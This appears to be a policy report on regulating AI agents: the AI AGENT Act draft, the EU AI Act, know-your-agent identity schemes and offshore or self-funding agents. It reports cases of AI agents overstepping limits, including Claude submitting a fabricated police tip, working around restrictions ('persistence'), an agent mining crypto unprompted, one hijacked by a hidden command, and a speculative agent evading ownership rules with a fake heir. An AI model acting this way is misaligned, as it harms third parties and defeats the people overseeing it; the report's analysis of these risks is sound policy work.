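The last case is Eva, a hobbyist who runs an open-weight model on her home computer to answer e-mail and sell old records online. She has no customers, so she is outside the definition, like Rui with his unhosted wallet. If she ran the same agent for thirty neighbours at 5 euros a month, she would be a provider. She would not be one if she ran it free for her father, because that would not be a business.

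### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft on 29 June out of concern about competition. He wants people to be able to use an agent of their choice on a large platform instead of the platform's own. A platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to maintain an interface through which such agents can shop, post and change settings on the same terms as the user.

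The draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform in a way that is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". The provider is any entity that "operates or offers" such an agent, which would probably include both the travel company and its supplier. Unlike the VASP definition, this one also covers users who run an agent only for themselves. Eva would therefore have to register before her agent could use a large marketplace's interface, but not before it could sell her records on a small site.

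Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents use an interface. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they comply. The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent could apparently work for months before anyone checked it.

Certification bodies would publish standards for agents and periodically assess providers against them. The FTC would presume that a certified provider complies unless there is evidence that it does not. A body could not qualify if a single provider or platform owned it or supplied most of its revenue. But a body that earned all its revenue from five providers, at 20% each, would pass that test and still have good reason to please them.

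An agent would have these duties to its user:

- protect the user's data and use it only to provide the service, not for advertising or sale
- never benefit at the user's expense, cause them foreseeable harm, or act against their directions or reasonable expectations
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
- not hand its authority to another agent without the user's specific permission

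No contract or consent form could waive these requirements. Because software can't pay a fine, the draft requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and holds the provider responsible for a pattern of violations.

The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider or one of its agents broke these duties. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office describes this power as applying to repeat violations, but the draft's removal clause does not require more than one violation. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

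Warner's office says that only registered agents would get access, to keep out malicious apps like the quiz app that harvested Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The draft, however, allows platforms to refuse unregistered agents but does not require them to. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* points out that the FTC could not forbid platforms from dealing with providers that fail its standards. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act on the platform as the user. An unregistered agent could therefore be denied official access and still use the platform through its ordinary website.

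An exchange usually breaks the law if it serves customers without a licence, whereas Warner's register relies mainly on a reward for joining. That would give honest providers a commercial reason to register, but someone running a fraud would have little reason to and could present the agent's activity as their own.

The larger difference from crypto regulation is whom the duties protect. A bank checks its customers partly to protect everybody else, while a custodial user agent owes its duties to the customer. The draft has the FTC write rules to make each request for access verifiable, but it does not require the provider to check who the user is or to report suspicious users. The ban on sharing user data beyond what the service needs might prevent such reports. Platforms would report suspected breaches of their own privacy and security standards to the FTC.

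### Criticisms and prospects

Davis Wright Tremaine objects that the bill does not decide when an agent can legally commit its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when a properly registered agent makes a mistake. The firm also asks whether compulsory access would give attackers more ways into the platforms. To address harm to businesses and government from fraud, misuse or honest error, the draft only sets up a working group to develop proposals. That gives very little protection to those who have to deal with other people's agents, such as the hotels Daniel's assistant haggles with.

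The technology may not be ready either. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Rutgers law professor Goodman argues that developers cannot yet produce reliable records of why an agent did something. Goodman also argues that a user's wants are hard to specify, because people weigh price against quality, status and ethics. If an agent picks a hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission, it may be hard to tell a bad guess from self-dealing. The FTC may also be too political for the job since *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. That is a serious worry because the register would control access to the country's largest platforms.

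Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The U.S. Senate record lists no other sponsor. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it lapses and Warner would have to introduce it again.

The FTC, which would run the register, is not asking for it. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told a Reuters event in September that this was not the time for new laws. He considers companies responsible under existing law for what their agents do, and compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that covers controls on agents. Existing law has gaps, though. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws fit agents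 poorly, partly because they require a person to have gained access intentionally.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent is built on another firm's general-purpose model, both the model and the system around it are regulated. The model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer can therefore be three firms with different duties. These three roles fit the chain behind Daniel's assistant better than Warner's single category does.

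According to the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), the European Commission has confirmed that the AI Act covers agents, although the Act never defines the term. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. It also says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer.

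The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. An amending law that Cooley, a law firm, dates to 27 July 2026 postponed them. The timetable now runs as follows:

- On 2 August 2026 authorities began to enforce the Act, and chatbots and other interactive systems had to start telling people they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
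- On 2 December 2026 new prohibitions took effect. Systems that generate text, images or sound and were already on the market in August also had to meet a transparency duty by that date.
- On 2 December 2027 the duties for listed high-risk uses begin. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that falls under existing laws on particular sectors.

The two approaches treat the three cases quite differently:

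| Case | AI AGENT Act draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel's travel assistant | Its providers must register to use large platforms' interfaces | The provider must design it to tell people they are dealing with AI. Hotel booking is probably not high-risk |
| The insurer's coding agent | No registration, unless it acts for a user on a large platform | The insurer is the deployer, and also the provider if it built the agent. Few duties apply unless the use is high-risk |
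| Eva's home-run agent | She must register to use a large platform's interface | Deployer duties do not apply to purely personal use |

Singapore has a voluntary approach, under which nobody has to register. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, which advises firms to limit in advance what an agent can access and to keep people accountable for the agent.

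### What the four duties would become

Customer due diligence would mean knowing who the agent acts for and roughly what they use it for. The checks should depend on the action, since Daniel shouldn't have to show his passport to have an agent look for a hotel. An e-mail address might be enough for searching and drafting, while filing complaints with public offices or publishing reviews in bulk could require a verified identity. Whether other parties could see that identity is a separate technical problem.

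Record-keeping is the easiest duty to transfer. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied, since Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story". Goodman's doubts matter less here, because the police mostly need to know what an agent did and who asked for it, not why the model chose one step over another. A more basic weakness is that Warner's draft lets users tell an agent to delete its records, whereas banks keep records for years whatever the customer wants. Deletion protects Daniel's privacy but also lets a fraudster remove the evidence.

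Monitoring is harder, because providers usually lack a baseline for normal behaviour, except with narrow agents. If Daniel's travel assistant starts sending 3,000 complaints to the city of Lyon, the provider can see that this isn't travel. A general-purpose agent could be doing almost anything, and the provider would have to read its messages to find out. That is more intrusive than looking at payment amounts and payees, which is a reason to limit the monitoring duty to volume and signs of fraud or hacking.

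For AI agents, the counterpart of a suspicious transaction report could be a provider's report of a user who seems to be misusing an agent, or of an incident in which the agent itself went wrong. There is no equivalent of a financial intelligence unit to receive reports about users of agents, and a new one would need staff before it could handle them.

Incident reports are an easier place to start because they concern events that have already happened. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and on the 21st OpenAI reported that its agents were behind it. A duty to report promptly could shorten such gaps, and other firms could learn which weaknesses the agents had used.

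Several laws require incident reports, but not from agent providers as such. California and New York require them from developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, whose law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that rents a model and sells an agent built on it would not be covered. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, and the Commission plans guidance on this for 2026, according to European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

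Another bill in Warner's package would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents. The system is modeled on aviation's, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Voluntary reporting works in American aviation partly because pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. A system for agents would probably need similar protection, since a firm that reports an accident may otherwise invite an FTC investigation.

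### The burden on small firms

Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) argues that the AI AGENT Act would let start-ups compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. Guaranteed access to platforms would help them, but compliance would take a larger share of their revenue, because many of its costs are fixed. If logs, audits and a compliance officer cost $150,000 a year, a start-up with 5,000 subscribers at $10 a month would spend a quarter of its $600,000 annual revenue on compliance. A company with 5 million subscribers at the same price would spend 0.025%.

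Several think tanks and the trade group NetChoice made the same point in a letter about a different bill, on chatbots, according to R Street Institute's *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill*. Large technology companies back some of the signatories and would also benefit from fewer rules, but the arithmetic is still correct.

Small crypto firms do leave in response to licensing, but their leaving is not always a loss. When New York's BitLicense took effect in 2015, several exchanges, including Kraken and Bitfinex, stopped serving customers in the state rather than apply. Those were real businesses, so New Yorkers had less choice. Estonia, which had handed out crypto licences freely, tightened its law in March 2022. By May 2023 its financial intelligence unit reported that nearly 400 firms had closed or lost their authorisation, leaving about 100. But the unit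 had found firms with identical business plans and board members who did not know they were on the board. Many of the firms that disappeared were shells, so their closure was no loss to customers.

Neither case shows whether the surviving firms became more dominant, which matters most for agents. A few companies already develop the leading models and sell agents built on them, so rules that drive out independent providers could strengthen those companies further.

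Exempting small firms completely would be a mistake, because a two-person company's agents can send as many fake complaints as a large company's. Registration should instead be nearly free, as Warner's self-declaration could be, and the expensive duties should depend on what the agents can do. A firm whose agents only book hotels would then have to do little more than keep logs, while a firm whose agents file documents with public offices would have to verify its users, whatever its revenue.

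## Can identity information travel with an agent's actions?

On 18 July 2026 a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders received a tip. The sender recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description of the killer. Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model, had made up the tip during a test by its developer, Anthropic. The company told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

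Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". The police still called the delay "unacceptable", and Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

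To judge the tip, the police needed to know that software had written it, who was running the software, whether anyone had authorised it to contact them, and who to call about it. The form included none of this information. A register of firms that run agents for customers would not have helped either, because Anthropic was running this agent for itself.

Know-your-agent proposals would attach identity information to an agent's actions. Much of the technology is already in everyday use, and card networks have begun to apply it to shopping by agents. Public forms are a harder case, because a sender who shows no identification may be a person.

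### How a check would work

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that investigators would know whom to ask after an incident. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues described how users could delegate limited authority to an agent. They built on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets an app read your calendar without your password, and OpenID Connect, which many "sign in with" buttons use.

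Daniel's travel assistant could identify itself to the hotel in Lyon like this:

1. **Identifier.** The travel company creates a pair of keys for the assistant. It keeps the private key secret and registers the public key under its own name.
2. **Delegation.** Daniel signs in and approves a signed record that this agent acts for him.
3. **Limits.** The record states what the agent may do, for example book a hotel in Lyon for up to 300 euros in total, before Friday.
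4. **Check.** The hotel's website sends the agent a random number. The agent signs it with the private key, and the site verifies the signature with the public key. The site then compares the booking with the limits.
5. **Revocation.** If Daniel changes his mind or someone steals the key, the company cancels the registration, and the next check fails.

The limits should list the actions the agent may take instead of the ones it may not. Anthropic's instructions mostly listed forbidden actions, and sending a form to the police was not among them. An agent permitted only to read pages would have had no authority to send the form.

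The delegation is only as reliable as Daniel's attention to what he approves. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get constant approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex. Asking Daniel once for a clear set of limits is probably better than asking him to approve every step.

Like the Satoshi test for crypto wallets, the signature shows only that whoever answered has access to the key. It does not show which model is running, whether the agent understood Daniel, or whether what it writes is true.

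### One draft in detail

*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) specifies these steps for payments. The random number can be used only once and expires within 60 seconds, and a revocation takes effect within one second. A "trust authority" issues each agent a passport, which names the developer responsible for the agent but not the person the agent acts for.

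The authority also scores each agent from 0 to 100 on five equally weighted factors: whether someone has verified its code, how many of its past payments went through cleanly, how consistent its behaviour is, how long it has operated, and how few anomalies it has caused. Bonuses and penalties then adjust the score. An agent that scores below 20 can spend nothing. One that scores 80 or more can spend up to $50,000 at a time and $200,000 a day.

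Suppose Daniel's assistant is new but well behaved, and scores 100, 90, 80, 10 and 100 on the five criteria. Its average of 76 lets it spend $1,000 at a time and $5,000 a day, which is plenty for hotels. Marta's price-comparison agent would do much worse, because it makes 50,000 tiny payments a day, or about 35 a minute. Sharif treats more than 10 payments in a minute as an anomaly and deducts five points for it.

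The draft is also inconsistent about idle agents. Sharif writes that 90 idle days should effectively drop an agent to the lowest level, but the penalty is 30 points, so an agent with 80 points would fall to 50, a middle level. This is an early draft by one person. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone post a draft and lists this one as an individual submission. It shows the kind of decisions a working standard would require, but not what the industry will adopt.

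### The IMF note and the work at NIST

Davidovic and Tourpe's IMF note divides an agent's payment into intent, authorisation and settlement layers, and puts identity in the authorisation layer. The model can interpret Daniel's wishes freely in the intent layer, but fixed rules then determine whether the result fits what he signed. If it doesn't, the payment fails or goes back to the agent. Daniel approves a mandate in advance instead of each payment, and Davidovic and Tourpe think the law needs a workable concept of authorisation for this.

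They also ask regulators to consider moving from know-your-customer to know-your-agent requirements, an idea they credit to the World Economic Forum. Financial bots would have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. This is a suggestion from two authors, not IMF policy, and it covers only payments. Still, the link to a legal entity is the most useful part for other actions too. In Philadelphia, a company name and contact address would have given the police most of the information they lacked.

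NIST has concentrated instead on organisations that use agents for tasks such as managing staff calendars, analysing security data or helping to write software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to these agents. The project would cover linking each agent to a user, logging what it does and tracking the data that influenced it.

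For now, NIST leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources", which are the kind a police website faces. It makes sense for NIST to start where one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. But a company that recognises its own agents has solved an internal problem, like a bank that keeps good records of its own customers, whereas the travel rule is about what one firm tells another.

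NIST's August post explains that consumers are a harder case because they commonly give agents their own passwords. If Daniel does this, the website's records attribute his assistant's actions to him. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, tied to the user, and concedes that the secure method will also have to be the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that tie an agent to its user. NIST's series continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

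None of this is binding, though the law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks often influence supervisors and government purchasing. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US official, said in August that the government itself had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

Industry groups are also writing guidance, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that the identity systems agents rely on are "still maturing" in their use and deployment, and that users expect more of them than firms have built.

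| Scheme | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | In everyday use for people and apps, and increasingly for agents |
| Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Suite | Pilots and early products that register agents for card purchases |
| AP2's signed mandates | Published, but untested in court |
| ERC-8004, a registry of agents on a blockchain | A proposed standard. Voluntary registries exist, but few agents declare an owner |
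| FIDO credentials for consumers' agents | Early work |
| Sharif's passports and trust scores | One-person draft |
| NIST's guide for organisations | Planned |
| Compulsory registration to use large platforms' interfaces | Proposed in the AI AGENT Act |

### Compared with the travel rule

Know-your-agent resembles the travel rule in purpose, but differs on nearly every detail:

| | Travel rule, between two exchanges | Know-your-agent, as proposed |
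|---|---|---|
| Which data? | Names and account numbers of payer and payee, plus more about the payer for larger sums | The agent's identifier, who runs it, what it may do and how much it may spend. Only some designs name the principal |
| Who checks them? | Each exchange verifies its own customer | A provider or registry vouches for the agent, and the website checks the signature and limits |
| Who stores them? | Both exchanges, typically for five years | The provider or registry, and the website if it wants to. There is no common period |
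| Who is liable if they are false? | An exchange that skipped its checks answers to its supervisor | Unsettled |

Agents are easier to handle than token transfers in two ways. An agent contacts a hotel's website directly, so it can send its credentials with its request, without the separate network that exchanges need. The hotel can also refuse a booking before it takes effect, which an exchange cannot do with incoming tokens.

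The travel rule also identifies both parties to a transaction, while most know-your-agent proposals identify only the agent's side. The hotel learns about Daniel's assistant, but the assistant has no reliable way to tell whether the hotel's site is a fake set up to collect deposits. A consumer might care more about verifying the hotel than about verifying the assistant.

Liability is the largest gap. Davidovic and Tourpe explain that responsibility depends on whether the agent acted within its authority, and on whether the harm came from its own conduct or from the principal's instructions, but they consider the dividing line unclear. A signed record would at least provide evidence. If Daniel set a limit of 300 euros and the hotel accepted a booking for 400, the hotel could have seen that the booking exceeded the limit and should probably bear the loss. If the travel company wrote 3,000 in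 the record by mistake, the company should probably bear it. If a registry lists a travel company that doesn't exist, the hotel may have no claim on the registry unless it has a contract with it, so lawmakers would have to decide what registries owe to the sites that rely on them.

### What happens when only some take part

Know-your-agent also has a sunrise problem. An identifier is useless if the website never asks for it, and a website gains little by asking if most agents have none. The travel rule had this problem even though laws required firms to take part, and no law yet requires participation in know-your-agent.

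Missing data is also harder to interpret than in crypto. Most visitors who send a website a form without an identifier are ordinary people.

Suppose a site receives 1,000 forms in a week: 900 from people, 60 from identified agents and 40 from agents without an identifier. Refusing every form that lacks an identifier would stop the 40 agents and all 900 people. The site could instead use software that guesses which visitors are agents. If it catches 90% of the unidentified agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people, it stops 36 agents and 18 people, so a third of those it turns away are human. A ticket seller might accept that, but a police force that depends on nervous witnesses probably shouldn't.

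Shops will probably take part first, because Visa and Mastercard already set rules for the merchants that accept their cards, and a shop that recognises genuine agents can sell to them while blocking malicious bots. The police and city complaints offices have no such commercial incentive.

Public bodies could instead offer agents a separate interface that requires identification, and post a notice in a standard format that agents may not use the ordinary form. This voluntary scheme would do little against fraud, because fraudsters would ignore the notice, but it could prevent a good share of accidents. The Philadelphia tip was an accident at a company that reported itself, and a company like that would probably program its agents to obey the notice.

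Competing standards are likely to cause trouble for agents, as they did for crypto exchanges. The exchanges agreed on a message format but split over how to deliver it. For agents, delivery is the easier part, since many schemes use OAuth and ordinary web requests, but it is still unsettled what identity information to send. In 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public which details are essential to an agent's identity and whether they should be permanent or last only for one task.

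Schemes also differ over who vouches for an agent, which could be a card network, a blockchain registry, a trust authority like Sharif's or the agent's own provider. A small hotel can't evaluate all of these, so it will probably pay a vendor to do it, as many exchanges now pay vendors that link travel rule networks. That works, but it adds a cost and lets another company see the data.

### Identified agents can still do harm

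A tip can be signed and still be false. NIST also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a software flaw, or find a forgotten password that gives it more access. Anthropic saw similar behaviour in its own tests. According to Fortune, the company calls most of the behaviour it reported "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

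This is a serious problem for identity checks, because a check is a restriction. If an official interface turns an agent away, the agent could open the ordinary form and pass as a person. Telling the model not to do that is a weak safeguard. The provider should enforce the limits outside the model, for example with a program between the agent and the internet that blocks any form the agent has no permission to send. The fixed rules in Davidovic and Tourpe's authorisation layer follow the same principle.

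Identification can't prevent a harmful action, but it can shorten the time before someone answers for it. The travel rule doesn't stop criminal payments either, but it helps investigators know where to ask. In Philadelphia, identification would have needed some automation to be useful, because the tip sat unread in a spam folder. If the site had sent an automatic receipt to the registered operator, Anthropic might have noticed within a day that one of its test agents had written to the police.

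### Finding the person behind the agent

Identifying an agent does not identify a human. Sharif's passport names a developer, and the developer may know a user only by an e-mail address. The provider can tell investigators only what it has checked, so the value of the scheme depends on how carefully providers identify their customers.

Not every website needs the person's name. The hotel needs to know that somebody will pay and that it can reach a responsible company. If Daniel's assistant sends abusive messages, the hotel can report the identifier to the travel company, which knows who Daniel is. A court can order the company to disclose his name if necessary. The hotel then holds less personal data than an exchange does under the travel rule, but this works only if the travel company is honest and within reach of the courts.

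Chains of agents make this harder. Suppose Daniel's assistant asks one agent to find the hotel and another to book a restaurant. If it gives each a copy of his 300-euro limit and keeps its own, the three could together spend 900 euros without any of them exceeding its limit. Allotting 240 euros to the hotel and 60 to the restaurant avoids this, but then a 250-euro hotel is over the limit even if the restaurant costs only 40. Someone has to keep a running total that every agent checks before it spends.

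Each agent in the chain may also have a different provider, and the hotel may see only the last one. NIST describes work on "transaction tokens", which would carry the original authority down the chain and narrow it at each step. The older travel rule for banks suggests a similar answer, since each bank along the way must pass on the payer's information. Each agent could add its signature, and the hotel could check them all. The signatures would show who passed authority to whom, but they wouldn't settle who pays if the second agent misunderstood the first. That is a reason to hold Daniel's own provider responsible for any agent it brings in.

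### Privacy and the advantage of being large

A permanent identifier lets websites track people. If Daniel's assistant uses the same one everywhere, hotels and advertisers can combine their records of its visits and work out where he travels, even without his name. Sharif's draft lets anyone who has an agent's identifier look up its score, number of transactions and success rate without logging in. If the agent serves only one person, this information is partly a public record of that person's shopping.

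An agent could use a different identifier for each website, which its provider could link but the websites could not. But a reputation has to attach to something permanent. If agents can change identifiers freely, a bad one can start again with a clean record, as Huione did by changing its name. Attaching the reputation to the provider would avoid most of this problem and reward providers that police their users, though one careless customer could then damage the reputation that the others rely on.

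Universal identification could also favour large companies. Sharif makes agents wait at least 7, 14 and 30 days at successive levels, so a newcomer needs at least 51 days after reaching the first spending level to reach the top one. A start-up might run out of money during that wait, while an established travel company would hardly notice it. Websites may also accept only the few registries they know, and the firms that run those registries could charge for entry or favour their partners. Eva, who runs an agent at home, might not find a registry that will accept her.

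Open standards would help if any person or firm could register a key cheaply and websites had to judge agents by their registration rather than their brand. Limiting when identification is required would help more. An agent that only reads public pages, for example to compare hotel prices, should need no more identification than a person does. The case for identification is strongest where an agent spends money, signs something or writes to a public office.

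Even there, requiring identification can go too far. A witness who is afraid of a murderer might ask an AI agent to translate her account and send it to the police. If the police accepted tips only from agents that name the person behind them, she might stay silent. Her provider could instead certify that a real person had asked for the tip to be sent, without saying who. Nobody could have truthfully certified that for the tip of 18 July.

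## Could the rules reach agents run offshore or without a provider?

Rules for agent providers could probably reach most offshore firms, because those firms need customers, payments and usually somebody else's model. The rules would hardly reach people who run an open-weight model on their own computer. Agents that earn their own running costs fall in between, and very few exist so far. Governments could act through several kinds of business, but someone who misuses an agent needs none of them as badly as a launderer needs an exchange. The international schemes proposed so far also lack a penalty like FATF listing, which works through banks.

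### The offshore agent provider

If the supplier of Daniel's travel assistant moved to a country with no rules on agents and sold its app directly to Europeans, it would be much like an exchange in the Seychelles with customers in India. Lawmakers would again have to decide when a foreign firm is serving their residents, and regulators could again ask Apple and Google to remove the app.

An agent provider may be easier for regulators to reach than an offshore exchange. It usually rents its model from a developer, which can close its account, and it needs a card company or a bank if it charges a subscription. But it is harder to detect, because an assistant's e-mails and bookings leave no public record, whereas analysts can find an unlicensed exchange by its transactions on a public ledger.

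Nobody can count unregistered offshore agent providers until some country has a register, and at present these providers have few rules to escape. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 paper on emerging risks, found no consistent or enforceable global standard on AI and predicted that countries with little regulatory capacity would be slower to write rules. If a large market made agent providers register and check their users, some would probably move offshore, as crypto trading did when India taxed it.

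### Agents run at home

Eva's agent, which runs on an open-weight model at home, closely resembles Rui's unhosted wallet. FATF-style rules would not apply to her, which is the right result for someone selling old records.

Users who want to do harm are a harder case. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that users can remove an open model's guardrails. In its July 2026 review, the FATF warned that criminals with open-weight models and their own chips may bypass the safeguards of commercial AI platforms and automate deception, hacking and the planning of money flows.

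The FATF describes this as a possibility. It reports thefts of more than $1 million in virtual assets that involved fake profiles and deepfake job interviews, but it doesn't say that the thieves used open-weight models. It directs its advice at the firms it already covers. It says supervisors should take deepfakes and false identities into account when they inspect crypto businesses, and investigators should learn to use AI. It doesn't suggest duties for the people who publish models.

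Agents run at home differ from unhosted wallets in two ways that matter for enforcement. Rui's wallet leaves a permanent public trail, while Eva's agent leaves traces only with the people and services it contacts. But the agent needs an e-mail account and other people's websites, while the wallet needs only the blockchain.

Whether an agent can run without a provider also depends on hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a farmer's phone that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves without a signal. The strongest open-weight models are far too large for phones or most home computers, so people who want them often rent a server or pay a hosting firm. That company is a provider of sorts, though it may know only the user's payment method.

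No one can count home use properly, because a downloaded model sends back no record of who is running it. Open-weight models are good enough for serious use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent ones can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's products a commercial success.

### Agents that pay their own way

A protocol that nobody controls keeps running because its code sits on a blockchain and its users pay for each transaction. The nearest thing among agents would be one that earns enough to pay for its own computing. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out four levels on the way there:

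1. A person pays for the agent's accounts and computing, and can stop it by cutting them off.
2. The agent holds its own money and earns at least as much as it spends, but a single host can still switch it off.
3. The agent sets up copies of itself on new servers faster than anyone can take them down.
4. The agent also changes its own methods when its income dries up or a platform changes its rules.

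For the second level, expected revenue has to cover the cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention a model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. They also cite a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent with that cost and revenue would have about $32 a week left for everything else. That is close to breaking even, but the estimate combines the maker's best case with one person's LinkedIn post.

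Qu and colleagues found no fully self-sustaining agent. They also cite a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, but agents have improved so much since then that the figure is now a poor guide to their abilities. Cost is also unlikely to limit them for long, since prices are falling.

Early examples include Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a crypto wallet, which promoted a joke token until its holding was worth over $1 million. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that issue tokens to pay their costs and create successors, some of which have died out. Most such projects depend on selling joke tokens, so a change in one platform's rules could end them. In February 2026 a developer announced the Automaton, calling it "the first AI that earns its existence". Bankless, a crypto publication, noted that an agent of this kind pays for computing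 every time it starts up to look for work.

Counts of registered agents give a misleading idea of how common these are. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 agent identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August. But when Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, checked the three busiest chains in May, only about 12,000 of 173,000 identities had a valid registration file with a live service (3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). On Ethereum, 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the identities.

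Even among the 12,000, most agents have an owner, and they may not be earning anything. Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments over the x402 protocol on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049, or about 5 cents each. Probably only a handful of experimental agents cover their own costs.

### Does a self-funding agent have a controller?

The FATF sorts DeFi arrangements by whether somebody controls them and whether authorities can find that person. The same test works well on self-funding agents, because somebody usually wants the profits. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the money. All copies of an agent can share one wallet with the developer, each copy can keep its own wallet and pass on part of its surplus, or each can keep everything. They expect developers to prefer the arrangements that pay them.

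A developer who takes a weekly share of an agent's earnings would be easy to classify, since the FATF counts significant economic benefit as a sign of control. If the two share a wallet, the developer can also cut off the agent's funds by emptying it. Only an agent that keeps all its earnings resembles a truly decentralised protocol, and few people other than experimenters and those who want to cause trouble have a reason to build such an agent.

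An agent can also lose its controller by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes an owner who dies or loses the keys while the agent goes on trading. Some agents run inside secure hardware that hides their keys even from the person who launched them, so the heirs could not take over. The paper is built around a fictional standard from 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. In the last round, the agent gets around the standard by hiring people to pass the identity checks and naming a fake human as its heir. No real case is close to this, but any rule requiring every agent to have a registered owner would face the same problem that banks have with money mules.

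The comparison with DeFi fails because an agent has to keep buying computing power, while a smart contract can sit unused for ten years and still work. Hu and Fangting note that an agent without money freezes until somebody tops up its wallet. A self-funding agent therefore depends on more businesses than a protocol or Eva does.

### How much harm could they do?

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that crypto creates new kinds of AI harm, because nobody can reverse a payment, most addresses are not linked to a name, and a contract may keep running after its author wants to stop it. They describe three early incidents. An agent trying to tip someone $100 sent tokens worth $450,000. Another lost $100,000 to an attacker who secretly gave it a command. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found that an agent they were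 developing had started mining crypto without being told to.

The first two are expensive accidents in which an owner bore the loss. The Alibaba case is more worrying because the agent acquired resources nobody had asked it to, but its developers could see it and stop it. None of the three agents was beyond human control. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field, list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining crypto and AI, but say researchers still have to establish which of these threats are realistic.

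Qu and colleagues reply that rare systems can matter, as early computer viruses did, and that law and central control will affect how common such agents become, not whether they exist. That is probably true, but the same can be said of most crimes, and a rule that keeps such agents rare would still achieve most of its purpose.

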